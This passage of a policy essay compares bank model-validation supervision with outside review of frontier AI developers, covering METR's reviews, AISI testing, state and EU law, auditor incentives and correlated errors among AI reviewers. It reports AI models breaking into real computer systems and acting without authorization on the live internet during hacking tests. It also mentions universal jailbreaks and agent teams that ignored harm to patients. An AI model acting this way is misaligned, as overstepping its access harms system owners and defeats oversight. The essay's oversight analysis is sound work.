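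The most prominent critic is Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was vice chair for supervision when the bank failed and oversaw the 2023 review. RegReport's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025) quotes him as saying that a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by 30 percent by the end of 2026 would impair supervisors' ability to act with the necessary "speed, force, and agility". Barr has a stake in the argument, because his review faulted his predecessor's policies and the new ones resemble them. But that criticism drew on interviews with examiners.

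*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. A similar change in 2018 raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and delayed that supervision at Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to scrap the higher bar for criticism because it could hinder oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

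The new tests would suit frontier AI badly. They leave out harm to outsiders and prioritize probable harms over rare ones, but most of the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover are improbable for any single model. Examiners would also have little internal audit work to rely on.

### Validators without an examiner behind them

A bank has its own reasons to keep good validators. If its lending model underestimates defaults, the bank loses money on every batch of loans and will probably notice within a few years. A bank that wants to survive would check such a model even without outside examiners.

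This reason is weaker for models whose errors are rare or profitable. Suppose a bank spends $8 million a year on 40 validators, and their work lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. They prevent an average of $10 million in losses a year, so the bank should keep them. But in 99 years out of 100, an executive who dismissed them would have saved $8 million and caused no loss, and bonuses usually depend on the results of one year. It is even harder to rely on a bank to correct errors that reduce its capital requirement, since it profits from them.

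None of the evidence isolates the effect of outside authority. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both had examiners when their internal checks failed, so formal authority does not guarantee good validation. The ECB's review shows that forceful supervisors can find and correct faults that remain after internal validation, but it does not show that validation would get worse without them. The recent American changes may provide a better test. Researchers could compare US banks with banks in the euro area, where model rules are still binding, on the number of validators, overdue repairs and the share of model changes that lower estimated risk. The results may not mean much until a recession tests the models.

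For now, internal validators seem unlikely to stay independent for long at a company that gains from a favorable finding and does not bear most of the harm from a wrong one. That description fits frontier developers better than banks. Reputation and legal liability give a developer some reason to be careful, but a validator who wants to delay a valuable model needs someone outside the company who can insist on the delay.

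How an outside authority enforces its demands also matters. American supervisors found problems at Silicon Valley Bank but then needed many months to agree on what to do next. When the ECB limits a bank's use of a model, the limit starts at once, comes with deadlines for repairs, and usually stays until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has made them. This gives the bank a strong reason to finish the work quickly. An AI developer could face the same kind of limit on a new model, with an outside examiner deciding when to lift it.

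## Outside review of frontier developers

Today's outside reviewers of frontier AI models cannot impose limits as the ECB can. Most work by invitation, and the developer decides what they may see. A few laws have begun to add duties, and an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. Current reviewers meet the bank agencies' three conditions for effective challenge unevenly, doing best on competence, less well on incentives, and worst on influence.

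### METR's October 2026 review

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews what developers say about their risks. In October 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. A bank validator who likewise read only the developer's file and ran no tests would have fallen short of the 2011 guidance.

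METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

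METR's main reason for reassurance will not hold for long, because each new AI model is more capable than the last. Similarly, a bank could correctly say that a lending model is safe because only 500 loans depend on it, but this would no longer be true once 10,000 did.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

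Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed some wording and a point of method during the publication process, but none of their conclusions. Both sides deserve credit for that, though a reviewer who knows the developer holds a veto may write more gently from the start.

Anthropic does not appear to have changed a model, or how it uses one, because of this review. METR's earlier reviews led to changes, mostly to documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by five percentage points. METR also criticized the survey's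 sample size and wording, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected corrections into account. Much the same had happened in March with a report on sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later draft of that report than METR's first review did. In October 2025, the two organizations also revised both the pilot report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) before publishing them.

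Accurate reports are useful, but the bank agencies judged validation's influence by whether it had changed models or their use, and these reviews mostly came too late for that. METR published the May review about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Part of its evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since the release, which a reviewer can't know beforehand. By then Anthropic had given selected partners the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and METR (2026) noted in the updated review that its conclusions did not apply to Mythos Preview.

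The prospect of an outside review may do more to uncover problems than the review itself, an effect familiar to bankers who have prepared for an examination. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, without any question from METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

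### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people from METR have company computers and desks and can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

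On 5 November, METR published the first results in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the danger that AI systems take over so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast to control. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

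A bank that may have breached a limit would need to decide promptly whether to reduce the risk. METR reached its view almost four months after the date in question, in the same month that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, so here too outsiders would need the result under both the old and new versions.

METR's better access did not give outside readers more evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted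 evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Companies can copy good practices only if they see them in detail, Cotra argues, and publishing the evidence also lets scientists with no stake in faster progress take part and shows which evaluators are good. Cotra also doubts that evaluators should be "verifying" developers' safety claims for now, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

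Anthropic's reason for redacting is respectable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. Banks also keep their validation reports secret, but a bank examiner reads the whole report and can act on it. If no public authority sees the full version of METR's assessment, outside oversight depends on the published version, and redaction weakens that oversight. A developer could solve much of this problem by sending the unredacted version to a government body that can keep it confidential.

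### Friends, former colleagues and six desks

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

To support the first charge, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who was living with or dating someone under audit would generally have to step aside. People also move between Anthropic and METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic in August 2026 and preparing to join METR.

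Such a move has some advantages. A former insider knows where to look, as the developer of the lending model would if she became a validator, and Benton's stated reason for leaving was alarm at how the whole industry behaves. Bank law focuses more on moves in the opposite direction. It bars a senior examiner from taking a job at the bank for a year after leaving the agency, so that examiners don't go easy on a future employer. A sensible rule for AI would cover both directions, for example by keeping new recruits off reviews of a former employer for a year and requiring them to sell any shares.

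Friendship is a bigger threat to METR's independence than money. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models.

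Six people cannot check the work of a company with thousands of employees, any more than a few validators could recheck every loan. They can read the main arguments, question the people behind them and rerun some analyses. Comparing several companies partly makes up for examining each in less depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. The ECB had learned to spot banks with unusual approaches through the same kind of comparison.

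The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which gives METR some leverage, and so far METR has published harsh criticism and received more access afterwards. But in each of these reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen if, a week before a launch, METR concluded that the risk was high.

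### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no commercial stake in the models it tests. It employs specialists in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. It has some conflict of interest, because the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. Developers give AISI early access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release.

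Outside review has still had visible effects, mainly on safeguards. In a trends report at the end of 2025, AISI described attempts to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's refusals across a range of dangerous requests. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Because AISI succeeded both times, a developer could not call either system secure, but developers and the public can track how long it takes to find a jailbreak.

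Some findings led to repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that engineers had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because the government testers had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the collaboration as a success. Even so, these repairs are closer to what the bank agencies meant by influence than a corrected survey result is.

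AISI also publishes its own mistakes. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed the episode, described earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a hacking test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the report embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic. By the end of the month, Anthropic had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described changes to the company's security and a planned independent review with METR. It is hard to say how much AISI influenced these steps, because Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own five days before AISI's disclosure.

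AISI's position is therefore unusual. A developer that agrees with its findings can change a safeguard within days, but AISI has little recourse if the developer disagrees.

### What a tester can learn without seeing inside

Banks have long had to check models whose inner workings they could not see. A firm that sells a credit score may refuse to reveal its code, data or method because its business depends on them. Under the 2011 guidance, banks still had to validate these vendor models. They were to ask the seller for evidence about the design, intended use and test results, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where they could not see the code. They were also to compare the model's predictions with their own outcomes and plan for the seller withdrawing the product.

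If the bank had bought its lending model, a validator could still vary the inputs, compare the scores with a credit bureau's and, after two years, count the defaults. If there were twice as many as predicted, she would know the model was wrong for this bank's customers. She wouldn't know why, but she could double the estimates or recommend buying a different model.

An outside tester who can only send prompts to an AI model can do the first two of these things, by rewording a request to see how the answer changes and by comparing the model with its rivals. A single answer containing working instructions for a weapon proves that the model can produce them. Finding no such answer shows much less, because the result holds only for the prompts, model version and safeguards tested. Another tester might succeed with a cleverer prompt or a set of tools.

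More access shrinks this gap. A tester who can read the model's reasoning is more likely to notice when that reasoning treats the situation as a possible test. One who can use a version trained without refusals can measure the model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse, and one who can retrain the model can check for hidden abilities that a little training would reveal. The tester should also confirm that the model under test is the one the developer will release, because a last-minute update can make even sound results inapplicable to the released model.

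Outside testers mostly cannot use the bank's third method, which relies on the bank's own record of who repaid. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's logs of what the model did for customers and staff, and only the developer has them. AISI could not have searched Anthropic's 481 million transcripts for incidents. This is the best argument for giving outside testers employee-like access, since outside testing cannot replace examining what has already happened.

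Banks could also decline to buy a model if the vendor refused to provide the evidence they needed, a remedy that AI testers lack. A public tester who is refused access can say so, but the developer may release the model anyway. Large customers could put some pressure on developers by asking for an outside assessment before they sign a contract. However, few companies make frontier models, and one bank among thousands of customers has little bargaining power.

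### Duties in state and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could lawfully report that it used none. A developer that does use a reviewer chooses and pays that reviewer, and the two agree on what to examine.

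New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. It does not require an outside review either. Its most bank-like feature is that it puts the state's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises state-chartered banks and insurers.

A bad finding by a reviewer has no automatic consequence under either law. Officials can seek fines if a developer breaks its published framework or fails to make a required report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

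Holding developers to their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin said that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for compliance alongside its main policy, and that the second framework contains nothing binding about internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Calvin and Amodei may both be right. A bank could not limit what its examiners review by rewriting its own policy in this way.

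Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A weakness of this requirement is that the company under audit usually hires and pays the auditor, so much depends on which ties "independent" rules out. A test of ownership alone would allow a consulting firm that sells the developer other services, and a test of financial ties alone would allow an auditor whose closest friends built the model. METR would do well on the financial test, and a big consulting firm would do well on a test of personal ties.

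Financial auditing offers a stricter model. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the auditor of a US listed company answers to the board's audit committee instead of to managers, may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and must change the partner in charge every five years. A public board inspects the auditors. Legislators wrote these rules after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the company in consulting fees than in audit fees. An AI audit regime without similar rules would be open to the same conflict of interest.

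The auditors will also need detailed standards to audit against, like those accountants have for what counts as revenue. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address systems with one narrow task. In 2028 an auditor will easily be able to tell whether and when a developer ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests were good enough will remain a matter of opinion. An auditor who wants to be hired again may keep an unfavorable opinion quiet.

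The EU's Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer can make them harder to find by offering little access or a tight schedule.

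A bad result can have greater consequences in Europe than in the American states. The developer includes the outsiders' reports in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office, much as a bank's validation report reaches its examiner. The developer still decides first whether the risk is acceptable. But under the AI Act, European officials can evaluate a model themselves, appoint independent experts to do it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. They can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue. These powers have applied only since August 2026, so there is no record yet of how the AI Office will use them.

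### Evaluators placed by the government

In the essay announcing Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, which Gyges quotes, Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. A resident bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records, can stay without the bank's approval, and belongs to an agency that can order changes. METR's team also works on site and has much of the same access, but it has no legal right to that access, can't stay without Anthropic's approval, and can't order changes.

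The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would come much closer to the bank arrangement by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it could act on a troubling finding. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.

Examiners who spend years in one bank can come to see things as its managers do. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its president's request and found examiners who were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Outside evaluators at AI companies are likely to face the same problem. Rotating them among companies would help, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge they are there to gain, so a rotation every few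 years makes more sense than one every few months.

Competent reviewers would be harder to hire than in banking. Bank examiners earn less than bankers, but frontier developers can pay many times what a government evaluator earns. AISI has still recruited good people from the leading companies, partly because they find the work interesting and think it matters. A new American body would hire from the same small pool as METR, AISI, the EU's AI Office and the developers' own safety teams.

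Secrecy is the other trade-off. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, subject to redaction, while bank examiners must keep their findings about a bank confidential. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about any of the open findings against it. If government evaluators worked under the same confidentiality rules, the public could learn less about frontier models than it does now from METR. The law could avoid this by requiring a public summary of each serious finding after the developer has had a fixed time to respond.

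### Who pays the reviewer

Having companies pay for their own review becomes a problem when they can choose who gets the fee. Banks pay for their own supervision but don't choose their supervisors. The OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it oversees, and a bank that dislikes its examiner can't hire another. Banks could once get around this by changing agencies. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress abolished after the financial crisis.

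The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each normally hired and paid its own auditor. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

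Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit, which honest readings would not have done. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was modest, but the experiment changed only the audits.

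AI evaluators face almost the same incentive. An evaluator who wants a developer to hire them again next year has a reason to find that its model is just below a dangerous threshold. A legislature could copy the remedy by having developers pay into a fund and letting a public body assign the evaluators. The Illinois audits would be a natural place to try this.

But the experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each of central payment, random assignment and repeated measurements. The repeated measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are the easiest part to copy. If an evaluator misreports 10 of 100 results, a public body that repeats 20 chosen at random has about a 90 percent chance of repeating at least one of the false ones.

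A second measurement at a chimney shows whether the first was reported honestly, but a second team that fails to elicit a model's dangerous ability may only have been less skilled than the first. Repeating evaluations would work well for automated tests with clear scores and badly for judgments such as METR's view on the early-warning threshold.

Gujarat also had enough auditors to make a lottery meaningful. If only three organizations can evaluate a frontier model properly, and one of them is known to be lenient, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing it. New evaluators would also need months to learn a developer's systems. Assigning one evaluator for three years, without letting the developer refuse or renew the appointment, would probably work better than drawing lots each year.

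The plants had reason to care about the audit reports because the regulator that received them could fine the plants or shut them down. Without that threat, more truthful audits might have recorded the pollution accurately without reducing it. Developers in California and New York face no comparable consequence for a bad assessment, so changing how evaluators are paid there would improve public knowledge of a model before it improved the model itself.

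## When separate reviewers make the same mistake

Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, removes their incentive to bias a result, but it doesn't help catch a fault that every auditor would honestly miss. Two validators may have no stake in a model and still overlook the same error because they learned from the same textbooks and use the same data. A reviewer has independence of interest if no verdict benefits them. Two reviewers have independence of error if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Bank validation mainly provides independence of interest.

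### Aggregate model risk

The bank agencies came closest to discussing independence of error when they wrote about aggregate model risk, the combined risk of all a bank's models. The 2011 guidance, which survives in the FDIC text, says this risk depends on how models interact, their "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", and anything else that could adversely affect several models at once. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept that list almost word for word in 2026.

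Suppose a bank's lending model, reserve model and stress test all use the same forecast that unemployment will stay at 4 percent. If unemployment rises to 8 percent, all three will understate losses in the same quarter, even though each passed its own validation. A bank can find shared assumptions like this by recording each model's main assumptions in its model inventory and searching for repeats.

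The agencies did not extend this idea to the validators themselves. In 2011 they gave validators a reason to think alike by asking them to make sure that developers' judgments were consistent with published research and "sound industry practice". That helps catch an eccentric model, but not an error the whole industry is making. The agencies also wanted validators to compare a model with alternative theories, which is a partial remedy if someone has developed a good alternative.

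### What a second and third reviewer add

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious faults and their misses are independent, 4 percent of those faults will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses are correlated, the figure is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where 0.16 is the variance of one reviewer's misses (0.2 × 0.8) and *r* is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated misses and 1 for identical ones. With *r* at 0.5, 12 percent of serious faults get past both reviewers, three times as many as with independent misses. Once one reviewer has missed a fault, the other has a 60 percent chance of missing it too.

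How much a third reviewer adds depends on more than the correlation between pairs, so the table assumes a simple case. For half of all faults, the reviewers either all catch the fault or all miss it. For the other half, their misses are independent. This gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two reviewers.

| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all miss, if *r* is 0.5 |
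|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

In the correlated case, a third reviewer catches fewer than two more faults in every 100, and adding more similar reviewers cannot bring the share of missed faults below 10 percent.

A weaker reviewer with different blind spots would be more useful than a second expert who shares many of the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20 percent of faults and the second independently misses 40 percent, only 8 percent get past both. If the second is instead an expert who also misses 20 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, 12 percent get past both. An independent reviewer who misses 60 percent would do just as well as that expert. A bank that hires each validator for individual skill will tend to overlook these weaker but independent reviewers.

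### House prices before 2008

Before the financial crisis, most American mortgage lenders, investors and rating agencies assumed that house prices were very unlikely to fall far nationwide. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen (2008) reviewed what analysts wrote at the time. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) under five scenarios. In the worst one, house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years and losses came to about 17 percent. The analysts understood what falling prices would do, but they gave this scenario a probability of only 5 percent. National prices later fell by roughly a quarter.

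A separate validator would probably have accepted that probability. Average US house prices had hardly fallen in any year since the 1930s, so the usual data would have supported the assumption. Published research and industry practice mostly supported it too.

Banks also profited from the assumption, but many of the people who worked in mortgage securitization apparently believed it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether these people expected a crash by looking at how they managed their own homes. Anyone who did had good reason to sell or to put off buying, but on average they did neither. Moving them to a validation department would have changed their incentives but not their beliefs.

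A validator with different information might have done better. House prices had fallen sharply in Texas in the 1980s and in Southern California in the early 1990s, and loan officers could see that lenders were checking borrowers' incomes less carefully. A validator could also have started from the bank's failure, as in reverse stress testing, and asked how large a fall in house prices would cause it. Answering that question doesn't require agreement on how likely such a fall is, and the answer might have led the bank to hold fewer mortgages.

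### What AI evaluators have in common

The people who review frontier models come from a small field and can easily end up using the same public benchmarks, the same contractors to write test questions and the same AI models to grade answers. They also depend on the developer's account of how it trained a model. If that account omits a batch of training data that taught the model to hide its mistakes, every reviewer who relies on it may fail to look for the problem. METR, for example, worked only from Anthropic's own risk report in its October review. If three reviewers working this way agree that the risk is low, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate investigations.

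There seem to be no published estimates of how often METR, AISI and the developers' own evaluators miss the same problems. Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, which matters because developers now use these models to grade tests and monitor one another. Anthropic, for instance, relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts in its search for hacking incidents.

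### How far language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

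In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) converted such overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 2.6.

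When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened in about 0.02 percent of cases. Differences in question difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes on the same questions.

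If AI reviewers' misses were correlated at 0.39, two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of faults would both miss the same 10 percent or so of all faults. This is only an illustration, since Kohli's judges chose between fixed answers, while a reviewer has to search for faults.

Other tests have found similar overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of legal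 questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) is the study most directly about oversight. The researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a large Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41. The bias remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer therefore can't avoid it simply by choosing another company's model as the judge, since that model may make similar mistakes.

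Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the trend. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested. If the trend has continued, AI reviewers are becoming less independent of one another as developers rely on them more.

### AI systems as validators

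Banks have begun to build AI agents that help with validation. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, points out that a simple comparison with manual work overstates the agent's contribution, because part of the gain comes from ordinary automated tests that a bank could run without any AI. The paper proposes running those tests first and crediting the agent only with faults it finds that the tests missed.

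To try out this scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei planted five faults in six versions of an artificial credit-scoring model. The automated tests caught three. One of the two they missed was a group of borrowers with 45 defaults where the model expected 20, which the developer's note had called acceptable. A scripted "parrot" that only repeated the tests' findings would score three out of five under ordinary grading. Under the stricter rule it scores zero out of two, as it should, because it found nothing the tests had missed. Another script, which accepted whatever the developer claimed, also scored three out of five while endorsing all three of the developer's false claims. The study offers a good way to measure what an AI agent contributes, but it has not yet tested a real one, so it provides no evidence that agents contribute anything.

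Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Most models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

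With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computation and had no web search. More fundamentally, the test treats the researchers' preferences as correct. If they all share a mistaken view of which research is promising, a model that correctly rejects that view will score lower.

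Reviewers can also fail together because each leaves a problem to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping costs low, which was impossible. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, divided it up.

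With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and small with two weaker ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system. When they noticed patients being harmed, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as outside their task. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

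Some of the gap reflects a different tradeoff between cost and safety rather than a mistake. The result still supports the old complaint about the three lines of defense, that people relax when others are also responsible. A developer that adds AI reviewers should therefore name one person or agent who has to act on the reviewers' findings.

A flaw in a shared model could also affect many companies at once. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that when many agents run on one foundation model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model. Their numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning also applies to validation. If 30 banks check their lending models with the same language model, one blind spot in it could leave the same error undetected at all 30.

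### Making reviewers differ

In the best-known test of using different methods, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defense program in 1986. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents with different models and programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more of their 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

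Variety still helped, since running three programs and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But 387 is the average for a single program, and someone who could identify the best program might do as well without a vote. The shared failures suggest that reviewers need different starting documents. If every evaluator works from the same vague definition of a dangerous capability, hiring evaluators with different methods will only partly help.

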